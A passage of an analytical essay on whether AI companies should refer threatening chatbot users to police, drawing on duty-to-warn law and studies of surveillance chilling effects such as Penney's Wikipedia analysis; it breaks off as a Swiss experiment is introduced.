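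If the accusation is true, this is close to an ideal case for referral. The potential victim was a specific child in the farmer's family, and the warning crossed two borders to reach people who could protect the child. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The ban suggests they still took the danger seriously, though it does not prove his guilt.

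His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A message that reads as a plan might be an answer to a question from the chatbot or a line in a story that the two were writing together. The replies could also hurt his case, for instance if ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help and he dismissed the advice. Investigators are less likely to interpret a conversation correctly if they see only half of it, and a company that refers a case could easily send both halves.

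The dates also make the case a weaker illustration of OpenAI's figure. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the start of his detention at about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

### The therapist's duty

The legal argument for referral draws on a duty imposed on psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or should have determined, that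 a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 American states that impose such a duty, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat but do not require it, and four that do neither. The principle is therefore mainstream, though legal and medical scholars still argue about it. The general reasoning, according to Fortune (2026), is that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it may have to act.

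Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes that courts develop a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies, case by case. It would apply most clearly where a classifier has flagged a conversation and a human has reviewed it, as happened at OpenAI in June 2025. Depending on the danger, a company might meet the duty by restricting the account or by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, and discusses a lawsuit by a father whose son died by suicide. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it.

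Lior also argues that weak privacy law makes it easier to justify requiring AI companies to warn victims. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a professional promise of confidentiality, but an AI company has usually made no comparable promise. Lior is right about the company's obligations, but the argument is less convincing about what users lose, since many confide in a chatbot believing that the conversation is private.

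### What the company knows

A therapist has usually met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask more questions, while an AI company generally has only the text. Diab explains in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that threat assessment draws on a person's intent, capability and inclination, including any psychiatric or criminal history and access to weapons. Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and that a company's moderators can hardly have more expertise. Many violent chats also name no victim, so it may be unclear whom the company should protect.

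Diab, a Canadian law professor, points out that the police in British Columbia knew far more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did. Officers had attended several mental-health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized firearms from the household, which were returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. Diab sees this as a reason not to place the burden of prediction on AI companies.

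The same facts can also support referral. OpenAI had the messages and the police had the history, but neither had both. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a user owns a gun has a good reason to pass the question to someone who can check. On this argument, the company only needs to recognise the few cases that a better-informed person should review, not predict violence accurately.

It is uncertain whether that would have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. In Poddar's case, doctors who had examined him warned the campus police, who still released him. A referral prevents harm only if the police judge the case correctly and have the time and legal power to act on it. Each unnecessary referral uses up some of that time.

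### When confidentiality prevents harm

Confidentiality can also prevent violence. A person who trusts a listener may admit to a dangerous thought, and the listener can then try to calm them or persuade them to get help. If they expect to be reported, they may say nothing, so the listener can't help and the police get no warning. Diab expects that users would change or stop their conversations with AI if they believed anything they typed could lead to a police report.

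How much this matters depends on three quantities. Let t be the chance that continued conversation turns a dangerous person away from violence. Let r be the chance that, where talking fails, the company refers the person and the police prevent the attack. Let s be the share of dangerous users who go on confiding once they know about referrals. If those who fall silent get no help elsewhere, a policy of referral prevents more violence than a policy of strict confidentiality only if

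s × [t + (1 − t) × r] > t.

Suppose that talking works one time in ten and referral three times in ten. The bracket comes to 0.37, and referral does better as long as more than 27% of dangerous users keep talking. If the two chances are swapped, the bracket is unchanged, but referral does better only if more than 81% keep talking. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has published too little about outcomes to replace them with real ones. The 500 recommendations of professional help to Van Rootselaar evidently did not stop her. This counts against relying on conversation alone, though cases where such recommendations worked would not make the news.

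The inequality includes only violence. Most people who describe violent thoughts to a chatbot will never act on them, and the inequality leaves out the loss if they stop talking about them. A full defence of referral has to show that the lives it saves outweigh that loss too.

### Whether the law should require reports

Canadian ministers raised the prospect of legislation in February 2026, but the next step was voluntary commitments. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University policy researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revived online safety bill with an independent regulator. Companies would have to assess their risks and explain to the regulator how they escalate cases to the police. Owen and Hayes warned against relying mainly on compulsory reporting, because it would make companies disclose private conversations on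 a large scale and would apply only when harm was already close. Diab prefers negotiated standards, and Geist's objections to a lower reporting threshold also support that approach.

In the United States, plaintiffs are asking courts to recognise a duty to warn. Besides the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI is contesting a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. States have also passed laws on related problems. California's Companion Chatbots Act, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols and crisis referrals for minors, and Texas prohibits AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. As Owen and Hayes describe them, neither law requires a company to report a threatening user to the police.

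The main objection to a reporting duty is that penalties would push companies to report too much. A company penalized only for failing to report will weigh its own costs, which differ from the harm to society. Suppose a needless referral costs it $1,000 in staff time and complaints, while failing to report a real attacker costs it $10 million. It then saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent users whom the police visit. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

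Lior's version would reduce the problem but not remove it. A company that took reasonable care would not be liable just for guessing wrong, but companies cannot be sure what a jury will consider reasonable, and Schauer's argument about legal error applies to them as much as to a nervous speaker. They may report borderline cases to avoid liability. They could also monitor less so that they have no knowledge to act on, although Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness.

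American law already provides a partial test, because it requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That number alone does not show that the reports were wrong, but Cheon and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that this system had problems with report quality and overloaded the police. Reviewers can usually recognise an abusive image more easily than an intention to kill, so a similar duty to report threats would probably produce a larger share of mistakes.

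Some commentators would send reports to an independent body of threat-assessment professionals instead of the police. Canada's banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that decides what to pass on. Diab replies that such a body would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. This is a strong objection to making companies start scanning, but it is weaker for OpenAI, which already scans. There the new body would mainly change who decides whether to tell the police, and it could dismiss a mistaken report before an officer visited anyone.

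## The view that the effect is small or unproven

Some sceptics say only that nobody has shown that monitoring deters many lawful users, while others claim that it deters few. The stronger claim needs its own evidence, because an unmeasured effect could still be large. American judges and law professors developed most of the sceptical case in disputes over government surveillance. Sceptics can now also point to the growth of AI assistants, which more than a billion people use.

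### Fear as a ground for suing

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against people who argued that an Army programme inhibited them simply by existing. The Army had set up the programme, which kept files on political activity, after troops helped control the 1967 Detroit riots. It took most of its information from newspapers and other publications, sent agents to some public meetings, and stored the reports in a computer data bank. The plaintiffs could not point to anything the Army had done to them. Their lawyer told the trial judge that they were "not quite sure exactly what they [the Army] have in mind", and that this caused the chill. Penney later identified the same kind of uncertainty as something that strengthens a chilling effect.

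Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the government can violate the Constitution by deterring speech without banning it. But in the earlier cases he cited, the government had imposed something on people. One state had dismissed teachers for their political acts or associations, and a postal regulation had required people to request certain political literature in writing. Burger held that knowing about a data-gathering programme and fearing what the agency might do later was not enough. He also rejected a role for judges in constantly monitoring the Army's surveillance, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Laird v. Tatum*.

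The Court relied on that decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), when it turned away lawyers and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls and emails abroad. Justice Samuel Alito, again for a majority of five, required an injury that was "certainly impending". He found that the plaintiffs were relying on five guesses: that the government would target their foreign contacts, use the power they were challenging, get a special court's approval, succeed in collecting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages among them. The plaintiffs said they had already given up some conversations and would have to travel abroad to hold others in person. The Court replied that they could not create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

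Both decisions concern standing, the rule about who may bring a case in a federal court. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The Court did not determine in either case how many people had stopped speaking freely, and the trial judge in *Laird* dismissed the suit before that question could be tried. In *Clapper* the Court called the plaintiffs' costs the product of their fear, which seems to assume that fear had changed their behaviour, but it held that this fear did not entitle them to sue.

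Courts also vary in how much proof of a chilling effect they require. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) describes disagreement among courts over how far surveillance chills speech. In the 2021 case about charity donors, the majority accepted a risk of deterrence without requiring the proof that Justice Sotomayor wanted. Researchers therefore cannot treat a win or a loss in court as a measurement of the effect.

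Users of AI assistants differ from the plaintiffs in *Clapper* because the companies announce that they scan conversations. Users still have to guess whether the software will flag a lawful chat, whether a reviewer will misread it, whether the company will report it and whether the police will then visit. If each step had a 1 in 20 chance of following from the one before, one lawful chat in 160,000 would lead to a police visit. A sceptic can fairly say that such a small risk should not stop anyone from asking about their medication, but it may still stop people who think the risk is much higher.

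Burger's distinction helps sceptics less here, because AI companies attach rules and penalties to their monitoring. A ban is therefore more like the teachers' dismissals than like the Army's files, although the First Amendment does not ordinarily bind AI companies.

### Kendrick's two guesses

Leslie Kendrick's *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013) examines how courts use the idea of chilling when deciding which speech to protect. American law often protects a false statement if the speaker made it in good faith. The usual explanation, which follows Brennan's reasoning in *Sullivan*, is that courts excuse some false statements to give true speech "breathing space".

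Kendrick, a law professor, argues that this explanation requires judges to guess what people would have said if the law had been different, and then how much more people would say under the proposed remedy. She finds the evidence too imprecise to justify choosing one rule over another. As a result, she expects courts to rely on chilling inconsistently and reach outcomes that nobody can reconcile.

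A company that wants to know whether its monitoring deters too much faces the same difficulty. Suppose that a more lenient classifier would bring back R lawful questions worth v each, but would also let through X harmful requests that cost h each. The change is worthwhile only if

R × v > X × h.

The company could not calculate R from even a perfect count of the lawful questions that monitoring now deters. If monitoring deters 100,000 questions a month because users dislike being watched at all, a more lenient classifier may bring back almost none of them. Restricting who can read the chats might work better. The company would need separate evidence of how many questions each remedy would bring back and how much misuse it would allow.

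Kendrick does not deny that chilling happens, and she writes that it would be unsound to dismiss fears of it simply because nobody can measure them. Her argument therefore supports the claim that the effect is unproven, but not that it is small. Claiming that monitoring deters almost nobody also requires guessing what people would have asked without it.

Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015), in *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, showed that researchers can sometimes test for a chilling effect with data. They compared American states over more than two decades to see how bans on late-term abortions affected earlier, legal ones. Without a chilling effect, a ban should leave earlier abortions unchanged or increase them slightly, as some women act sooner to stay within the law. Instead, abortions in roughly the month of pregnancy before the cutoff also fell. The result held after the researchers controlled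 for the number of abortion providers and public opinion, and it lasted beyond the year in which a ban passed. Failed attempts to pass bans had no such effect, which suggests that the law itself caused the decline, rather than the publicity around it.

The study is good evidence that chilling can in principle be measured, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. Doctors who misjudged the limit risked criminal penalties for a modest personal gain, while most chatbot users face no such definite risk. Canes-Wrone and Dorf also chose to study abortion partly because they could not find suitable data on speech before and after a restrictive law.

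Penney believes that research has moved on from asking whether chilling effects exist to asking how they work. But his own survey of the field cites a 2020 review that found studies of chilling "scarce and scattered", with a particular shortage of work on how companies' practices affect people. Boing Boing (2016) quotes a study that found no significant direct link between perceived surveillance and speaking out in general.

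### People who share ever more

David Sklansky, a law professor at Stanford, doubts that surveillance stifles independent thought, debate, personal growth or friendship. He calls the belief that it does the "stultification thesis". Penney summarizes Sklansky's reasons in *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, a Princeton CITP blog post that criticizes them. Sklansky argues that people share a great deal about themselves online, that employees keep using email their employers monitor, and that officials keep writing to one another even though freedom-of-information laws can expose what they write. He also argues that young people who grew up with digital surveillance seem, if anything, more expressive and experimental than earlier generations.

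Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a similar argument about politics. He saw no sign that Americans had become less politically active during twelve years of expanding surveillance. He could hardly think of a period with as much robust debate since the late 1960s, when the government was also watching its citizens. The Army was compiling the files at issue in *Laird* at that time.

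Penney replies that Sklansky and Posner expect surveillance to produce something like George Orwell's *1984*, and so discount effects that are harder to see. He has a point, but an effect that is hard to see may also be small. Sklansky's examples have a more specific weakness, which is that the volume of messages can stay high even when people take sensitive subjects elsewhere. Employees may still send plenty of email after moving their complaints about the boss to a private phone, and officials may write as often as before but telephone about anything embarrassing.

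Despite his doubts about chilling effects, Sklansky wants the law to protect privacy as a refuge from society as well as control over information, according to Stanford Law School's *David Sklansky*. A chatbot that someone uses as a diary is arguably such a refuge. A person could agree with him that monitoring deters few people and still object to a stranger reading those conversations.

### What growth can hide

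His argument looks stronger when applied to AI assistants, because their use has grown while reports of monitoring have multiplied. More than a billion people use AI despite OpenAI's announcements about police referral and the news of the Florida arrest. That growth would be very hard to explain if monitoring frightened most people away from assistants altogether.

However, growth in use cannot show that people still ask everything they otherwise would. For example, a hypothetical service has 100 million users who each ask ten questions a week, and 2% of those questions (20 million) are sensitive. A year later it has 200 million users who ask just as often, but only 1.5% of their questions (30 million) are sensitive. Sensitive use has risen by half, but if the share had stayed at 2%, users would have asked 40 million sensitive questions a week, 10 million more than they did.

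Monitoring need not be the reason for a lower share of sensitive conversations. Newer users may mostly want help with spreadsheets, which would lower the share even if no one held back. Figures for total use cannot distinguish that explanation from fear of monitoring, and they exclude people who never opened an account because they expected someone to read their chats.

A further problem for the argument is that people cannot fear monitoring they have never heard of. The Cato Institute's *Has Technology Killed the Fourth Amendment* notes that technology that erodes privacy often escapes criticism only because few people know it exists. Most of the chatbots Christakis compared do not warn users about human reviewers in the interface, so heavy use could reflect confidence in the companies or ignorance of what they do.

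The overall reduction in sensitive questions equals the share of users who know about monitoring multiplied by the fraction of their sensitive questions that they drop because of it, assuming that aware and unaware users would otherwise ask such questions equally often. If 10% of users know and they drop half their sensitive questions, the reduction is only 5%. If awareness rose to 80% and the newly informed users reacted in the same way, the reduction would be 40%. They might well react less, because worried people are probably the first to read about monitoring. Even so, a small effect today could grow considerably as awareness spread.

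### The privacy paradox

Christakis reports a gap between chatbot users' concern and their conduct, an example of what researchers call the privacy paradox. Sceptics usually give more weight to what users do than to what they say, because people can express concern in a survey without having to give up a useful answer.

Users can worry about monitoring and use a service heavily while still withholding some questions because of it. Suppose a user would pay $5 to avoid the discomfort of asking a sensitive question on a monitored service, and the value she places on the answers is spread evenly between $0 and $20. She asks only when an answer is worth more than $5 to her, so she withholds a quarter of her sensitive questions. She would say in a survey that monitoring bothers her, and the company would see only the three-quarters she asked.

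A sceptic could point out that the user drops the least valuable questions, which account for only about 6% of the total value of the answers. That is true only if she can tell in advance what an answer is worth. Someone who decides not to ask about a mild symptom may not know it is an early sign of something serious.

Behaviour also reveals little when people have few choices. Claude's users cannot turn off safety monitoring, so those who object must put up with it, censor themselves or leave. Someone who needs the assistant for work may keep using it despite strongly disliking the monitoring. *Privacy Nicks (2024)* criticizes the law for treating whatever people tolerate as acceptable, which allows companies and governments to go a little further each time. This is a good reason not to treat continued use as consent, but it does not show that people are holding back. People who have grown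 used to monitoring may well ask more freely than they did at first.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the sceptics would be a finding that users who know about the monitoring ask lawful questions about drugs or violent thoughts as often and as frankly as otherwise similar users who do not know. This would also have to hold for people with more to lose, such as foreign students worried about their visas. A study would need enough users to detect a modest change. If it could detect only a fall of 20% or more, finding no effect would not show that the fall was below 5%.

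The sceptics' view would be weakened if users who knew about the monitoring asked fewer sensitive questions, or described their problems less candidly, while asking about recipes and spreadsheets as often as before. The evidence against it would be stronger still if the sensitive questions returned after the company stopped letting staff read the chats. Sceptics could still argue that little was lost if users had taken those questions to a search engine and got equally good answers.

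They should also define "small" beforehand. If a billion people each asked one sensitive question a month, deterring 1% of those questions would mean 10 million fewer each month. Many people would accept that loss if the monitoring prevented several killings a year, but far fewer would if it prevented none.

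## Searches and page views after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and passed to journalists. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The surveillance was already years old, but few people had known about it. Researchers treated the news as a natural experiment, an event they did not control but could study much like a laboratory treatment. If knowing about surveillance deters lawful reading, people should have looked up fewer sensitive subjects after June 2013, while their other reading stayed the same.

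### How an interrupted time series works

Comparing average traffic before and after an event can mislead if traffic was already growing or shrinking. An interrupted time series allows for this by fitting one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·P + e

Y is the number of views in month t, a is the starting level, and b is the trend before the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so c is the size of the jump. P is 0 up to and including the first month after the event and then rises by one each month, so d is the change in slope. The last term, e, is random variation.

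Suppose a group of sensitive articles drew 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110 thousand views in the six months before the news broke, and 92, 91, 90, 89, 88 and 87 thousand in the six months after. On the old trend, the seventh month would have had 112 thousand views, so the jump is −20 thousand. The slope went from +2 to −1 thousand views a month, a change of −3 thousand. By the twelfth month, the model's estimated loss is 35 thousand views, because the old trend would have reached 122 thousand. The six-month average fell by only 15.5 thousand. Much of the difference between these two figures comes from the model's assumption that the earlier growth would have continued.

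That assumption can make a chilling effect appear when there was none. Suppose nobody is afraid to read the articles, and monthly views stay at 100 thousand except in the fifth and sixth months, when news of a bombing raises them to 112 thousand. A line fitted to the first six months rises by about 2.7 thousand a month and predicts almost 114 thousand for the seventh. Views are back at 100 thousand by then, so the equation shows a drop of about 14 thousand and an end to the growth. To guard against this, researchers look for comparison articles that the same news would affect but that readers have no reason to fear opening.

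### Penney's 48 Wikipedia articles

In 2016 Penney applied this method to English Wikipedia. He took terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and studied the 48 articles that matched them. Because someone else had drawn up the list, it is unlikely that he picked articles whose traffic happened to fall. He did not assume that readers knew about the list. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

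To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and had them rate each topic from 1 to 5. When he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, the average answer was 2.62. This was higher than their ratings on his other questions but below the midpoint of 3. The typical rater leaned towards reading about these topics despite monitoring, so a large fall in views would have to come mostly from a minority who were more worried.

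Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. The regressions gave these results:

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 995,085 views (over 30%) | No significant change |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | 693,617 views (24%) | Turned from rising to falling |
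| The 30 on terrorism with high sensitivity ratings | 225,867 views (26%) | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security | 90,921 views (19%, not significant) | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 12,721 views (2%, not significant) | No significant change |
| English Wikipedia as a whole | 15% | Kept rising |

Penney also compared 26 of the most popular Wikipedia articles, such as those on Google and the television series *Breaking Bad*, and found no significant change.

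Two wars in Gaza pushed views of the "Hamas" article to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, against an average of about 72,000 in the other months. The second spike came in the next-to-last month of the data, where one extreme value can easily tilt a fitted line. Removing the article was reasonable, and Penney reports the results both ways, but his evidence for a lasting chill depends on removing it, because the trend did not change significantly with the article included. The immediate fall in views appears in both versions.

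The share of that fall specific to terrorism is less certain. Penney subtracts the 15% fall across English Wikipedia, which leaves 11 percentage points for the most sensitive articles and 4 for those on domestic security, a gap of 7 points. After he corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls become 25% and 7%, a gap of 18 points. Before that correction, the gap between the most sensitive articles and the infrastructure articles is 24 points. The estimated gap therefore ranges from 7 to 24 points, depending on the comparison articles and the statistical method.

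Penney relies on the fact that the falls in the comparison groups were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. But a 19% fall could be real and still not be significant if the data are noisy. Testing the difference between the groups directly would have given stronger evidence. The domestic security articles also have a weakness as a comparison, because news about government surveillance may have led people to read about security agencies, which would have hidden a fall in the articles' usual readership.

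### Fear or fading news

A press article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that distraction, rather than fear, may have lowered the count of page views. News about the NSA dominated the headlines for months and may have drawn readers' attention away from terrorism.

The pattern of page views makes this a serious objection. Keller reports in *The Chilling Effect Is Real* that monthly views of the articles Penney studied rose from 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before June 2013, then returned to 2.2 million. In Penney's analysis without "Hamas", the immediate fall equals nearly 17 months of the earlier growth, which put views back at roughly their level at the start of 2012.

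Some of the interest in terrorism that followed the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have faded even without Snowden's disclosures, and Penney's equation has no term for this. His comparison articles on infrastructure cannot correct for it either, because a bombing gives few people a reason to read about bridges or port authorities. Articles about memorials to the victims of earlier attacks might have worked better, because interest in them should follow terrorism news and reading them should not make people feel like suspects.

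Penney's figures also allow a rough test of the two explanations. If fear caused most of the fall, the articles that raters found most sensitive should have lost a clearly larger share of their readers than the wider group did. They lost 26%, compared with 24%. This is only weak evidence against the fear explanation, because the wider group consists mostly of the same articles and the raters found none of the topics very alarming. But the small difference gives little support to the idea that people particularly avoided the most incriminating pages.

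News can greatly increase this kind of reading. During a war in Gaza more than a year after the disclosures, views of the "Hamas" article rose to about 17 times their usual level. Penney suggests that curiosity may have overcome people's concerns about surveillance, or that the war attracted new readers who worried less about it. In either case, any effect of surveillance was small compared with the effect of the war.

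The fading-news objection therefore undermines the size of Penney's estimate and his suggestion of a permanent chill, but it does not show that there was no chill. Penney acknowledges that his data end too early to show how long any effect lasted. He also summarises a 2015 study by Sören Preibusch, who examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that protects anonymity, up to January 2014. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour right after the disclosures, but that the change faded quickly.

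### Google searches in 41 countries

Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied search terms in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, which they revised several times after 2014. They combined words from the Homeland Security list with embarrassing terms and, according to Priceonomics, 50 relatively neutral ones. Raters judged separately whether a search could get someone into trouble with the government and with a friend, which let the researchers distinguish fear of the state from embarrassment. The published version covers 41 countries and 523,340 observations, according to *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues.

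The estimated fall in searches depends on the version of the paper and the search terms it covers. VICE reported that the first draft found a fall of 2.2 percentage points. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes 2014), published that April, contains Tucker's own account, which put the fall in the United States at about 5% for terms that might interest the government. A later version of the paper found a fall of roughly 10% for terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government. Because these estimates cover different sets of searches, the larger figures do not mean that people became more afraid.

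The differences between countries are more informative than the total. People outside the US searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. A loss of interest in terrorism would not explain this difference, but fear of the NSA might, because US law gave foreigners much weaker protection from its surveillance. However, comparing many groups of terms across many countries will produce some differences by chance, and this one would be more persuasive if the researchers had predicted it beforehand.

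*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, fairly criticized headlines for the "wild exaggeration" that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It accepted that there had been a small but definite change, and pointed out that some other categories of terms had fallen by a similar amount. Those falls make it harder to link the change to government surveillance alone, though people who have just learned of mass surveillance may well become cautious about embarrassing searches too.

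The data come from Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches in the same place and period, rescaled so that the highest value is 100. It does not publish the number of searches, so a rise in overall traffic could look like self-censorship. If people search for a term 1,000 times out of a million searches one month and 1,000 times out of 1.1 million the next, the term's share falls by 9% even though the number of searches for it has not changed.

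Comparing sensitive with neutral terms mostly answers this objection, because the extra traffic lowers the index for every term alike. The comparison does not show how many searches people gave up, since a fall in the index from 50 to 45 could mean a loss of a hundred searches or a million. IZA World of Labor adds that Google does not fully describe its method or keep track of versions. A researcher who repeats the analysis may get different figures and be unable to find out why.

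Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* used the same tool to measure interest in the agency itself. Searches about the NSA spiked after the disclosures and soon began to decline, but when the article appeared they were still at 19 on the scale of 100, about twice their earlier level. If fear depends on salience, it should follow roughly the same course, with a sharp peak and a much smaller remainder. However, people can search for news about the NSA without fearing it.

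### People who took their searches elsewhere

Marthews and Tucker acknowledged that some people might have moved the same searches to another search engine. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, provide evidence that some did. They analysed weekly traffic from January 2012 to December 2015 to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. Their interrupted time series shows that traffic began to rise strongly in June 2013. They also found that the share prices of the largest cybersecurity companies responded little to the disclosures.

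The rise in DuckDuckGo's traffic is better evidence that surveillance changed behaviour than a fall in page views, because fading interest in terrorism could reduce page views but would not by itself move people to a more private search engine. The disclosures may also have publicised DuckDuckGo, since journalists writing about Google's role had reason to mention alternatives, though the new users were still responding to news about surveillance. Rosso and colleagues treat the shift as a chilling effect, but it is mainly substitution, since these people still ran their searches.

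The Wikipedia and Google data cannot show what individuals did. Wikipedia counts a page view each time someone loads an article, so one student revising for an exam may account for twenty views. The counts that Penney used also do not show which country readers were in, or whether those who stopped reading were afraid, were bored or had switched to another encyclopedia.

Readers' motives are also hard to separate. People read about dirty bombs because of a film, a school essay or a news report, and a very few may be planning an attack. The articles Penney studied drew about 2.5 million views a month, and would-be attackers are too few to explain more than a tiny part of a fall of hundreds of thousands. Many of the lost views may have come from people with only a passing interest, who would hardly have missed the article. The loss matters more if some of the missing readers needed the information,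 and page counts cannot show whether any did.

### Laws that punish speech

People learned from the disclosures that someone might be watching them, but they were not threatened with punishment for reading. Researchers have also studied laws that came with penalties. In January 2018 Germany's NetzDG, a law against online hate speech, began requiring large platforms to remove clearly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Maaß and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Festic and colleagues, examined more than 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages belonging to German parties and media outlets. The share of comments deleted per post rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, but the number and tone of the comments showed no further sign of self-censorship.

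This is a fairly weak test of whether monitoring chills speech, because NetzDG threatened platforms with fines and gave individual commenters little new to fear. Deletions are also ambiguous, because only those made by the commenter could be self-censorship. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* reports that 99.7% of deleted comments in a German sample from Facebook were legal, but that the data could not show whether the platform, the page's administrator or the commenter had removed them. Lawful comments removed by someone else would be closer to false positives.

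Hong Kong's national security law of 30 June 2020 made it a crime to advocate secession, among other things. In its first six months, police arrested at least 100 people under it, at least 24 of them on charges involving speech. Yet Mak, Koo and Rojas (2022), in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, surveyed 504 Facebook users before and shortly after the law took effect and found no direct chilling effect. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and those who feared it did more to control who could see their activity. These precautions were associated with more political engagement after the law took effect.

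*Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) found clear signs of self-censorship on Twitter. Hong Kong users were over a third more likely than a random comparison group to delete or restrict their accounts, and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. Wang and Mayer separately analyzed about 7 million posts by 1,500 Hong Kong users and found that posts on politically sensitive topics became less common after the law and kept declining.

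The deletions are the stronger evidence. Someone who loses interest in a protest stops posting about it, but has no reason to go back and remove last year's posts. The decline in sensitive posts is harder to interpret, because the mass protests of 2019 had raised political discussion to an unusual level, and some decline was likely even without the law. The comparison group cannot correct for this, since people elsewhere rarely discussed Hong Kong politics. Collecting the posts in August 2022 created a bias in the opposite direction, because the sample left out users who had closed or locked their accounts by then, and they may have been the most frightened.

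The two Hong Kong studies can both be right, because Facebook users could keep talking to a smaller audience, while many Twitter users had a public record that the police could read. If this explains the difference, people have less reason to fall silent when they can shut out the observer they fear. Users of AI assistants mostly lack that option, because their privacy settings do not stop reviewers from reading flagged chats.

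### A company watching its own users

A closer parallel to AI companies is Google, which in March 2012 began combining the information it held on each user across its services. Using Google Trends, *Anonymity & Autonomy* (Cooper, 2017) found that searches for terms such as "abortion", "HIV" and "suicide" fell by about 3–7% over the first month or two, relative to neutral terms such as "weather". Health searches fell most. Cooper disclosed that Google is a donor to his academic programme, though he had no financial support for the study itself.

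Cooper's study is useful because the observer was a company and the searches were mostly lawful and personal. But Google's change only made its user profiles more complete and added no risk of losing an account or being reported to the police. AI companies warn users of both, so monitoring could have a larger effect on people who take the warnings seriously. The effect could also be smaller, since many people use an assistant without knowing that staff may read flagged chats.

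In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker and Marthews grant that overt surveillance of one person signals more interest in them than mass collection does. If so, studies of the Snowden disclosures may understate the effect of a warning email on the user who receives it. They are a better guide to users who have only read about monitoring in the news. Tucker and Marthews also argue that policymakers can now stop debating whether surveillance chills behaviour and decide what to do about it. That is premature for a company choosing between safeguards, because the studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain and provide little evidence about which safeguard would reduce it.

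A company would also have trouble applying Penney's method, an interrupted time series, to its total traffic. Suppose sensitive questions to an assistant grew by 10% a month while a new model was attracting users, then levelled off just as an arrest made the news. All the missing growth would then be measured as chilling, even if growth had stopped only because the rush of new users had ended. Comparing sensitive questions with neutral ones would help only if the new model had attracted both kinds equally.

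The company, however, has better data than Penney had. It can follow the same accounts over time, compare users who saw a warning with similar users who did not, and check whether people deleted old chats, as Twitter users in Hong Kong did with old posts.

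## Experiments that remind people they are being watched

The public learned of the Snowden disclosures all at once, so researchers had no comparable group of people who had not heard the news. In an experiment, researchers can create a comparison group by choosing at random who receives a reminder of surveillance. If those people hold back more than the others, fading interest in a news story cannot be the reason. Experiments are less realistic, however, because the reminder is usually a short text on a screen and participants know they are in a study.

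### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Festic and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far on everyday internet use. They studied dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection, storage and analysis of people's digital traces. In September and October 2023 they sent 19 prompts to a sample representing German-speaking Swiss internet users. They analysed data from the 827 of the 1,026 people sampled who completed at least 12 prompts.

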